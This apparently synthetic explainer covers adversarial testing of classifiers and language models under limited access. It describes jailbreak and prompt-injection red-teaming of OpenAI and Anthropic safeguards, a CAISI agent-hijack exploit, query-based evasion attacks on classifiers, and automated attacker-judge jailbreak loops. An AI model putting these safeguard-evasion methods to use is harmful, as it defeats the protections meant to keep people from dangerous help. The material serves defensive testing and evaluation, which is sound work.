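# Adversarial testing of machine-learning and language models with limited access, while keeping the model private

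## What is limited-access testing, and what does it mean to keep a model private?

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail, to measure and repair the model's weaknesses. For example, an image classifier may label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A prompt may get a language model to give weapons instructions it was trained to refuse (a jailbreak), or a sentence in a web page may redirect an AI assistant that reads the page (a prompt injection). Companies test their own models this way, and outsiders do too, because they bring different methods and have less reason to stop early.

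In limited-access testing, an outside party (the tester) attacks a model with permission, through an interface controlled by the party that holds the model (the owner). This is a compromise, because the tester usually finds more when it can see more of the model, while the owner wants to show as little of it as possible. The tester rarely gets the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who copies them has most of the product.

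### One engagement

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began attacking the safeguards OpenAI uses to prevent biological misuse of its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received, and the list does not include model weights. The testers had prototypes of unreleased safeguards, "helpful-only" variants of the models, which lack certain guardrails, and the internal policy on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought (the written-out reasoning) of the monitor models that check conversations for problems. OpenAI switched off selected mitigations so that the testers could attack one layer at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

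The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a whole class of forbidden requests. They probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they probed again, with roughly weekly meetings through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about product configurations that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, because developing an attack that evaded all of them took sophisticated technique and raised many moderation flags, which would probably lead to a ban in ordinary use. This is OpenAI's account, and both sides had reason to present the work as a success. UK AISI did confirm that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tooling and safeguard details.

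The testers had more access than an ordinary attacker would, and OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users would have found some of the same failures much harder to reach. The findings are still realistic, because a small team with a few months needs some advantage to stand in for a much larger group of attackers with more time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Government testers received model versions with different levels of protection, from none to full, along with documents on the safeguard architecture and direct access to the scores of the classifiers that flag harmful content. As in OpenAI's case, Anthropic gave testers extensive access to the safeguards, and its list of resources does not include the model's weights.

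This access depends on voluntary agreements and can lapse. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two firms' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the firms to hold the models back pending an American review, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). In October, the minister quoted in that article said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all.

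### What a model computes before it answers

How much a tester learns from one query depends on how much of the model's computation reaches it, so it helps to know what there is to see. A classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, the classes. For each input it computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

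$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the class with the highest probability. If the tester alters the input slightly and the top logit drops to 1.6, the top probability falls to about 0.57 but the label stays the same. A tester who sees the logits or probabilities can tell that the change brought the model closer to giving a different label, while one who sees only the label learns almost nothing.

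A language model performs the same operation again and again, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as its classes. In the notation of Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, a model with weights $\theta$ takes the tokens so far and outputs a distribution $f_\theta(t_i \mid t_0, \dots, t_{i-1})$ over the next one. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability. Logarithms are convenient here because the probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. They also stand very close to the logits, since

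$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the subtracted term is the same for every token. A tester who sees the log-probabilities of all tokens therefore knows the logits up to a single constant. The practical difference from seeing text alone is large. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a log-probability of about −6.9, which a tester with the full distribution reads off after one query. A tester who sees only sampled text would need several thousand samples to estimate the same number with any confidence.

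### Three levels of access, and the disagreement over their names

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, such as a label from a classifier or text from a language model. Grey-box access adds some internal signal or control, but not the weights themselves. The tester might see log-probabilities or activations (the intermediate values inside the network), or might be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access gives the tester the model's full internals, including its weights and gradients, or an interface that provides the equivalent. Gradients measure how an output or an error changes with a small change in the input or in a weight.

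Black-box testing can find serious flaws. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had earlier received a preview of ChatGPT Agent, attacked the released product. Its team found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked unexploitable, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

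The definitions above are close to those of Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, who sort access by what the evaluator can see and do. They count log-probabilities, logits and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Full activations and gradients are white-box, and so is fine-tuning with a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) of the evaluator's own design. Helpful-only models, and the option of turning safety filters off, stay in the black-box class, because they change which system the tester queries and expose nothing inside it. They count the responses of safety filters as grey-box. On this scheme, Anthropic's government testers had grey-box access to the safeguards, whatever they had to the main model. A level of access belongs to a component, and one engagement can mix several.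 (Charnock and colleagues also bundle access with information about the model into levels that they label AL1 to AL3.)

Other authors define black-box and grey-box access differently. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call access "blackbox (with logits)" when the attacker receives scores for every possible class or token, and "blackbox (generation only)" when the attacker receives only text or a label. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), defines grey-box by what the attacker knows, for example the architecture but not the values of the parameters. Huang and colleagues, who study how to infer facts about a training set, use grey-box to mean that the attacker has black-box queries, knowledge of the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and a similar dataset to practise on.

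The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary, and it too defines black-, grey- and white-box by what the attacker knows about the system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat "query access", which returns either labels or confidence scores, as a capability instead. In one of their examples, a grey-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters but not the training data. Charnock and colleagues would call that attacker's access white-box.

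Most of the confusion comes from using one set of names for both what a tester knows and what the interface returns. A tester can know a lot about a model whose interface returns little, or the reverse. Classifying access by signal suits testing done with the owner's permission better, because the owner chooses which signals the interface returns. Sharing an architecture diagram is a separate decision from turning on log-probabilities. Below, the three names therefore refer to signals and controls, and knowledge of the architecture or safeguards counts separately, as information. Which meaning is used affects how to read an attack success rate, which is the share of test goals, or of attempts, on which an attack produces the failure sought. A "black-box" rate in the sense of Nasr and colleagues may depend on scores that a text-only interface never returns.

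### The query budget

Access is also limited by the query budget, the maximum number of inputs a tester is allowed to send or can pay for. Maloyan lists it alongside limits on an adversary's computing power and time. Some attacks need a large budget. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens that breaks a model's refusals, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. A strict rate limit rules out attacks on this scale, and Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may leave evaluators with too few answers for statistically significant results. An account ban also limits the number of queries, but the tester can't predict when it will come, which is one reason why OpenAI's decision to disable bans for UK AISI mattered.

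A robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model passes as a function of the number of attempts $n$, where passing means avoiding unsafe assistance in all $n$. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time, but a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal, but the example illustrates how quickly a good score can fall as attempts increase.

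Nasr and colleagues set no limit on their attackers' computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a day of computation on a GPU cluster can break it. This seems like the right standard for judging defences. But a tester with a week of access and a metered interface cannot meet it, so their failure to find an attack is weaker evidence that a defence is secure.

### What "private" covers

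Model privacy is the secrecy of a model's weights, architecture and other proprietary details. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that security engineers would call this "confidentiality", but observe that researchers on adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" as the top-level term for two kinds of attack. Data privacy attacks may reconstruct training records or infer whether a given person's record was in the training set. The other kind, model privacy attacks, target the model itself. The main example is model extraction, in which the attacker infers information about the model from its answers.

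The line between the two is not always clear. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, then used the models' output to estimate what share of the patients had a certain attribute, such as being female or asking about a digestive disorder. NIST classifies this as a data privacy issue. But the share describes the dataset as a whole, and the hospital or company that owns the data may well be the one with an interest in hiding it.

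Both kinds of leak can happen while the model's files stay safe. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints (saved copies) of GPT-6 Astra and restricts who can reach them, which helps prevent theft of the weights but doesn't affect what the model's answers reveal. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can protect data and parameters during training, but someone who later queries the finished model may still extract information about either.

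An owner usually has four things to hide: the model's weights, its architecture, its training methods and the design of its safeguards. The weights are valuable to anyone who wants the product without paying for it. A competitor could use the architecture and training methods, including how data is selected and filtered and how the model is trained for safety, to help build a rival. Details of the safeguards, such as a filter's thresholds or known weaknesses, would help an attacker get past them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next, even without bad faith. Some owners also keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential, under contract terms like those reproduced in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

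The tester also has material to keep private, chiefly its test prompts and the code that scores the answers. A model owner that sees the prompts can train on them, possibly by accident if logged queries end up in a later dataset. The next model's score would then partly measure familiarity with the questions. An owner that sees the scoring code can likewise tune a model to meet its criteria.

How much a tester needs to hide its questions from the model's owner depends on the test. When UK AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI supplied the forbidden queries, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, and the testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them. UK AISI had no questions to protect, and it wanted OpenAI to learn of the attack. But when a tester measures what a model can do and hopes to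 repeat the test on the next model, the questions have to stay unseen. For some outside evaluations, OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", a promise not to store the tester's data. The prompts still pass through OpenAI's servers, so the tester has to trust that nothing there keeps a copy.

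## How can a tester attack a classifier that returns only scores or labels?

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from an image that the model labels correctly. The tester looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the model mislabel the image, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. The change has to be small because a large one could make the original label wrong, as when a stop sign is painted over with a speed limit. The limit, written ε, is usually the most that any single pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label that the tester chose in advance, which is much harder when the model has a thousand labels.

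A tester with white-box access can compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each pixel, and then take repeated small steps. An interface that returns only scores or labels provides no gradient. The tester can instead compute a gradient on a different model and hope it works on the target, estimate one from the scores, or infer a direction from the inputs at which the label changes.

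### Attacking a surrogate

A surrogate model is a model that the tester controls and attacks in place of the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this approach on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier with about 95% accuracy that they could query for labels but not inspect.

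The attackers started with only 100 digits, drawn on a laptop trackpad. The MetaMind model labelled these images, and the attackers trained a surrogate on them. From each image they made a new one by shifting every pixel by 0.1, in whichever direction raised the surrogate's score for that image's label. These new images lie where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so their labels are the most useful for correcting it. Images made by adding random noise had not worked. The attackers sent the new images to MetaMind for labels, retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. The set doubled in each of six rounds, to $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ images.

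With the surrogate's weights in hand, they could use an ordinary white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, c(x, y)\big)$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the surrogate's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever increases the error. At ε = 0.3, the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the images made this way. A second surrogate, whose training started from 150 images of a standard test set, raised the rate to 84.24%.

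Both surrogates were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 67% and 81%. Transfer requires the two models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the label changes, to run in similar directions near the images under attack, but it doesn't require an accurate copy. In a second experiment, on road signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71%.

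But an ε of 0.3 is large, since it lets every pixel change by almost a third of its range. When Papernot and colleagues repeated the digit attack on a model of their own, about 85% of the adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.5 and only 22% at ε = 0.25. The surrogate's architecture also mattered. Across nine architectures, transfer ranged from 43% to 76%. An exact copy of the target's architecture did best, and removing the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, caused the largest drop. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, but the range seems too wide for that description.

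Targeted attacks transfer less reliably between models, according to earlier work cited in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). It is easier to make two models both stop labeling an image as a 3 than to make both label it as an 8. An owner can also train the target on adversarial examples made with other models, which defends against transfer attacks in particular, according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019).

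More recently, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tested transfer on a small neural network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. The attacker altered the measurements to push the wine's estimated market value from about 1.4 to 3. Attacks computed on a different architecture worked almost as well as attacks computed on the target itself. An attacker with a third of the training data typically missed that goal by 0.73, and one with only the seven least informative measurements missed it by 1.36, which suggests that the second attack moved the estimate only a little. The data seem to have mattered more than the architecture here, but the target had a single hidden layer of three neurons, so this may not hold for large classifiers. In a simpler simulation, where the attacker's data and assumptions differed from the target's,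 an attack meant to inflate the model's uncertainty failed to transfer at any strength tested.

A surrogate can also supply a first guess for an attack that then queries the target. PARS-OPT, from *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), uses surrogates to improve a gradient estimate built from the target's labels. The paper reports that PARS-OPT and a version without surrogates were more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks. Using a surrogate this way looks better than pure transfer, because the target's answers can correct a bad guess.

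### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the interface returns scores, the tester can use them to estimate a gradient. The tester raises one colour value of one pixel slightly and queries the model, then lowers the same value and queries again. The difference between the two scores gives the slope for that value. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. For a 224×224 image, each gradient takes about 301,000 queries.

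Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by moving all the pixels at once in random directions. In the notation of *Output Randomization* (2021), slightly rearranged, their estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

where

- $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values;
- $L$ is the number the tester wants to change, such as the probability of the correct class;
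- $u_i$ is a random direction, a list as long as $x$ with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution;
- $\sigma$ is a small number that sets how far to move along each direction;
- $m$ is the number of directions.

The bracketed term measures how much the score changes along $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a vector that points along $u_i$ if the score rose and in the opposite direction if it fell, with a length that grows with the size of the change. The average of these vectors over many random directions approximates the gradient.

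Each direction takes two queries, so 25 directions take 50 queries instead of 6,144. The estimate is much rougher, because with 25 directions in 3,072 dimensions, only about 9% of its length lies along the true gradient and the rest is noise. But the noise changes direction at every step, while the useful part keeps pointing the same way and adds up.

Here is one step of the attack on a model with two inputs. Suppose the score is $3x_1 - x_2$ and the model gives the correct label when the score is positive. The tester, who doesn't know the formula, starts at $x = (1, 1)$, where the score is 2. The tester uses $\sigma = 0.1$ and two directions, $u_1 = (1, 1)$ and $u_2 = (1, -1)$, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

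- Along $u_1$, the model returns 2.2 at (1.1, 1.1) and 1.8 at (0.9, 0.9). The difference is 0.4, which contributes (0.4, 0.4).
- Along $u_2$, it returns 2.4 at (1.1, 0.9) and 1.6 at (0.9, 1.1). The difference is 0.8, which contributes (0.8, −0.8).

The sum is (1.2, −0.4). Dividing by $2\sigma m = 0.4$ gives $g = (3, -1)$, which is the gradient of $3x_1 - x_2$. With $u_1$ alone, the estimate would have been (2, 2), so using too few directions can give the wrong sign, as it does here for $x_2$. To lower the score, the tester moves each input by a fixed step against the sign of $g$. A step of 0.1 leads to (0.9, 1.1), where the score is 1.6. After each step, the tester brings any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to within that limit, then estimates the gradient again.

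Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only the top label and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. In this case the attack starts from a picture of the target class, so that class is already the top label, and gradually blends in the original image while keeping the target class as the top label.

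With the label alone, they made a substitute for the score. They added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the target label survived. The attack still succeeded on 90% of the images they tried, but took a median of 2.7 million queries. They quote a commercial price of \$2.40 per thousand queries, at which a typical attack would cost about \$28 with full scores and \$6,500 with labels. So an owner who hid the scores made the attack over 200 times more expensive without removing the weakness. (An owner can also round the scores or add noise to them, which disturbs the small differences that the estimate relies on.)

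### Finding the decision boundary from labels

Decision-based attacks use the labels directly, which avoids the queries needed to imitate a score. In the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), the tester starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. The tester then tries random changes that bring it closer to the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. This works on any model that returns a label, and Brendel and colleagues applied it to two commercial classifiers. But each discarded change takes a query, and the attack makes no further use of the result.

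HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, also uses the discarded answers. It begins by bisecting the straight line between the original image and the misclassified one, querying the point halfway along. If the label there is wrong, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original, and if the label is correct, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries narrow it to $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$ of the starting distance.

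In the two-input example, suppose the tester now sees only whether the label is correct, and searches between the original point (1, 1) and the misclassified point (1, 7), where the score is −4. The label is wrong at the midpoint, (1, 4). It is correct at the next midpoint, (1, 2.5), and wrong at the one after that, (1, 3.25). The queries converge on (1, 3), where $3x_1 - x_2$ is zero. After ten queries, the interval containing this point is about 0.006 long.

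The boundary is useful because labels there carry information about direction. Far from it, a small random change almost never alters the label, so the answers are all the same. On the boundary, about half of all small changes give a wrong label and half a correct one, and which ones do so depends on how the boundary is tilted. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

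where $x$ is now the boundary point, $u_b$ is one of $B$ random directions of length 1, and $\delta$ is a small distance. The function $\phi$ is +1 if the label at the new point is wrong and −1 if it is correct. It resembles the estimate from scores, but each direction gets a plain vote for or against.

At (1, 3), take the four directions right, left, up and down. A step left or up makes the score negative and the label wrong, so $\phi$ is +1 for left and up and −1 for right and down. Multiplying each direction by its $\phi$ and averaging gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has the right signs but the wrong proportions, since the score falls fastest along (−3, 1). Using many random directions corrects the proportions, and Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches the true direction as $\delta$ shrinks. Since bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, they also subtract the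 average $\phi$ from each value, which reduces the noise when one label is more common than the other.

The tester then steps from the boundary along the estimated direction, further into the region where the label is wrong. If the label becomes correct, the tester halves the step and tries again. Another bisection, from the new point towards the original input, finds a boundary point that is usually closer to the original than the last one, and the cycle repeats. The number of random directions starts at 100 and grows slowly, so that the estimate becomes more precise as the boundary points get closer to the original.

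In untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.56 from the original after 1,000 queries, against 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. (These are straight-line distances over all the pixel values, not the per-pixel limit ε.)

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (September 2026) compared current label-only attacks at fixed budgets in *GuidedRay*. They argue that much of the difficulty in a targeted attack lies in finding a direction that leads to the target class at all, before any refinement. Their attack uses only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. It alters a reference image of the target class by rotation, cropping, noise or a change of colour, and records for each pixel whether the altered image is brighter or darker than the original. This pattern is a candidate direction, and the attack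 uses one query to test a single point along it. If the model returns the target label, the attack keeps the direction and refines it. Otherwise, it tries a new candidate. The table gives their success rates for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03. Adversarial training, in the last column, means that the owner trained the model on attacked images with their correct labels.

| Attack | Ordinary model, 1,000 queries | Ordinary model, 5,000 queries | Adversarially trained model, 5,000 queries |
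|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 1.2% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 5.7% |

On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries with one reference image of the target class, and on 77.4% with thirty, so a tester who can collect more such images can succeed much more often with the same number of queries. However, the perturbation limit was ε = 0.2, four times the limit in Ilyas and colleagues' 2018 experiments, so a label-only attack with a few thousand queries is still considerably weaker than one with scores and more queries.

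### Attacking text, where the inputs are words

The estimates above query the model at $x + \sigma u$, which requires an input that can change by small amounts, as a pixel can change by 0.01. Words can't be changed this way, so attacks on text classifiers replace them with synonyms. If the interface returns scores, the tester can rank the words by their influence on the score and replace the most influential first. If it returns only labels, earlier methods mostly improve the text one position at a time and don't go back, so an early choice can rule out a better combination later.

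Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, search over combinations instead. Their attack first replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes, then puts back as many of the original words as it can. This leaves a set of changed positions. In each round, the attack picks one of these positions at random, proposes another synonym there and computes a rating for the new text:

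$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x)$$

The factor $A$ is higher for positions that often appeared in earlier texts that changed the label, so the attack uses its earlier queries to identify which words matter. $Q$ measures quality, with a weight of 0.50 for having fewer changed words, 0.25 for similarity in meaning, 0.15 for grammar and 0.10 for fluency. The attack compares the proposal's rating with that of the current text and accepts or rejects the proposal partly at random, so it sometimes accepts a worse text and escapes a dead end. This method adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method in statistics. The attack queries the target only after accepting a proposal, so rejected proposals use some computation on the tester's own machine but none of the query budget.

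Guo and colleagues tested LBA on 500 texts from each of four datasets. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, they attacked BERT, an older language model often used for classification, with 400 queries per text. LBA and the four other label-only attacks all succeeded on 87.31% of the texts, because they begin with the same random replacement and differ only in how they improve the result. LBA changed fewer words, 4.21% compared with 14.14% for the next best method, or about 9 words per review instead of 30. Against a version of GPT-4o, on Yelp reviews with 200 queries, the attacks shared a success rate of 50.74%, and LBA changed 22.31% of the words, compared with 31.35% for the next best method.

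In the same experiments, TextFooler, a score-based attack that ranks words by their effect on the score, succeeded on only 40.30% of the IMDB reviews within 400 queries and on 75% within 1,000. It succeeded less often than the label-only attacks despite having more information, probably because ranking the words of a long review uses up much of the query budget, while the label-only attacks start with a large random change and reduce it later. When TextFooler succeeded, it changed fewer words (3.06%), possibly because it had succeeded on the easier reviews.

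A tester also needs to check that a successful attack on text hasn't changed its meaning, which isn't necessary for a small change to pixels. If the synonyms alter what a review says, the new label may be correct. Ten volunteers read LBA's altered texts and gave the original sentiment for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews, but for only 70.4% of the much shorter reviews in a dataset called MR. Some of the volunteers would have misjudged the original reviews too, but a tester who reports success rates on short texts without such a check probably overstates the model's weakness.

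### Using partial knowledge of the model

A tester often knows something about the target, such as its likely architecture or the kind of data it learned from. Arce and colleagues propose a way to use this without betting on a single surrogate. The tester lists candidate models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ and gives each a weight $\pi_i$, the tester's degree of belief that the target resembles it. The weights sum to 1. The attack then aims at the weighted average of the candidates' predictions:

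$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i(y \mid x')$$

Here $p_i(y \mid x')$ is the probability that candidate $i$ gives to label $y$ for the altered input $x'$. In the full version, each candidate's prediction is an average over the parameter values that are plausible given its training data. To estimate the gradient, the tester draws candidates at random according to their weights, so more credible candidates influence the direction of the attack more.

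The tester can then use the target's answers to update the weights. Suppose there are two candidates, each with weight 0.5, and the target labels an image "stop sign". The first candidate gave that label a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the new weights are in the ratio $0.5 \times 0.9$ to $0.5 \times 0.3$, which makes them 0.75 and 0.25. A few dozen well-chosen queries could rule out most of a long list of candidates, and the tester can then focus the attack on the rest.

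Arce and colleagues describe the mixture but report no experiment with it. Their transfer tests used one substitute at a time, and the models predicted quantities, not classes. They also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, but with full access to the model. That attack made the classifier so uncertain about ordinary digits that its uncertainty no longer helped to tell digits from letters. In older work that Chen and colleagues cite, adversarial examples built against several networks at once also fooled a network the attacker had never seen, which gives the mixture some indirect support. However, the method can't help if nothing on the list resembles the target. Bayes' rule would still give one candidate the most weight, and the attacker couldn't tell from the weights alone that this candidate was wrong.

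### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, because anyone can send it the adversarial example and see the wrong label. A failure is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) follows the usual convention of calling an attack unsuccessful if it finds no valid example within its query budget.

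The comparison by Yuan and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. If a tester had run only Sign-OPT on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, with 5,000 queries per image, 92% of the images would have appeared to withstand a targeted attack. GuidedRay, on the same model and with the same budget, leaves 19%. On ImageNet, an older attack called RayS failed on all 1,000 images. By ordinary statistics, a tester could then be 95% confident that RayS would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar images. This would be true, and yet GuidedRay found adversarial examples for 40.2% of them. A larger sample would make the estimate for RayS more precise without correcting the impression it gives of the model. (RayS was built for untargeted attacks, but a tester could make a similar mistake with any tool that doesn't suit the task.)

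The nearest adversarial example may be closer to the original image than the distance an attack reports. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 72 after 1,000 queries to 11 after 20,000 on the same model. Much of the model's apparent robustness at 1,000 queries was therefore due to the small number of queries. Chen and colleagues quote 0.96 for a white-box attack, and their own attack, HopSkipJump, did not come close to that within 25,000 queries.

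If an attack fails, another attacker with the same method, budget and limit on the size of the change would probably fail too. This is useful to an owner who can hold the public to a similar budget. A failed attack is more informative alongside a comparison. HopSkipJump succeeded on 51.8% of images against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and on 1.2% against the adversarially trained one, so the low second figure isn't due to a broken attack or a budget too small for any model. Adversarial training clearly made the search harder. But GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% against the same defended model, so the 1.2% understated its vulnerability, and a later attack may raise the figure again. To rule out every adversarial example within a given distance, the owner would need a robustness certificate, which is a mathematical proof.

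## How is a language model attacked and scored through its interface alone?

Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on classifiers. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a language model's text is the failure the tester was looking for. A jailbreak prompt may produce a refusal, an evasion, a confident but useless answer, or real help with something dangerous. A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually have another language model judge them. The reported success rate then depends on the judging model and the number of attempts, as well as on the target.

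### The attacker, the target and the judge

Most automated red-teaming (adversarial testing by software) uses three models in a loop. The tester writes down a goal, such as getting the target model to produce malware. An attacker model turns the goal into a prompt, the target answers through its ordinary interface, and a judge model scores the answer against the goal. The attacker then writes a new prompt based on the answer and score, and the loop continues until an attempt succeeds or the query budget runs out. The tester can start from prompts that worked on a surrogate, as with classifiers, but a surrogate isn't required.

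Two methods from 2023 made this design standard. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker repeatedly rewrites one prompt. In TAP, it follows several lines of revision at once, arranged as a tree. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both methods the software pastes earlier prompts, answers and scores into the attacker's prompt, while the attacker's weights stay fixed. The attacker therefore improves only as far as it can work out a better prompt from a growing record of failures.

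The judge also limits what the loop can find. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that an attacker trained against an ordinary content-safety classifier may learn only to elicit profanity, and that such classifiers are trained on few examples of malware or data theft. They had a large model write a separate scoring rubric for each goal, and used the rubrics to train an attacker with 8 billion parameters. An unreadable output received a low reward, a readable attack that failed received slightly more, and a successful attack received a high reward. The trained attacker also beat the untrained one on goals left out of training. The team scored the answers for those goals with detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, so the attacker's improvement was not limited to the judge used in training.

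### Asking the same thing again

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the requests succeeded. They then sampled 100 answers per request at their software's default temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. By their strictest judge, half of the requests had at least one harmful answer. After reading the answers themselves, the researchers informally estimated the figure at roughly 42%.

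If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$, or 63% in the earlier example of a hundred attempts at 1% each. This formula applies to a single request, but some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that 90% of requests never work and the other 10% work one time in ten. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, almost all of the second group and none of the first will have worked at least once, so the success rate is about 10%. The average success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

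*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero. When the number of attempts $N$ is large, the share of requests that remain unbroken is approximately

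$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. If α is 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many. A tester who estimates α from a modest number of attempts per request can predict the results of a larger budget, provided that the Beta curve fits and the attack stays the same.

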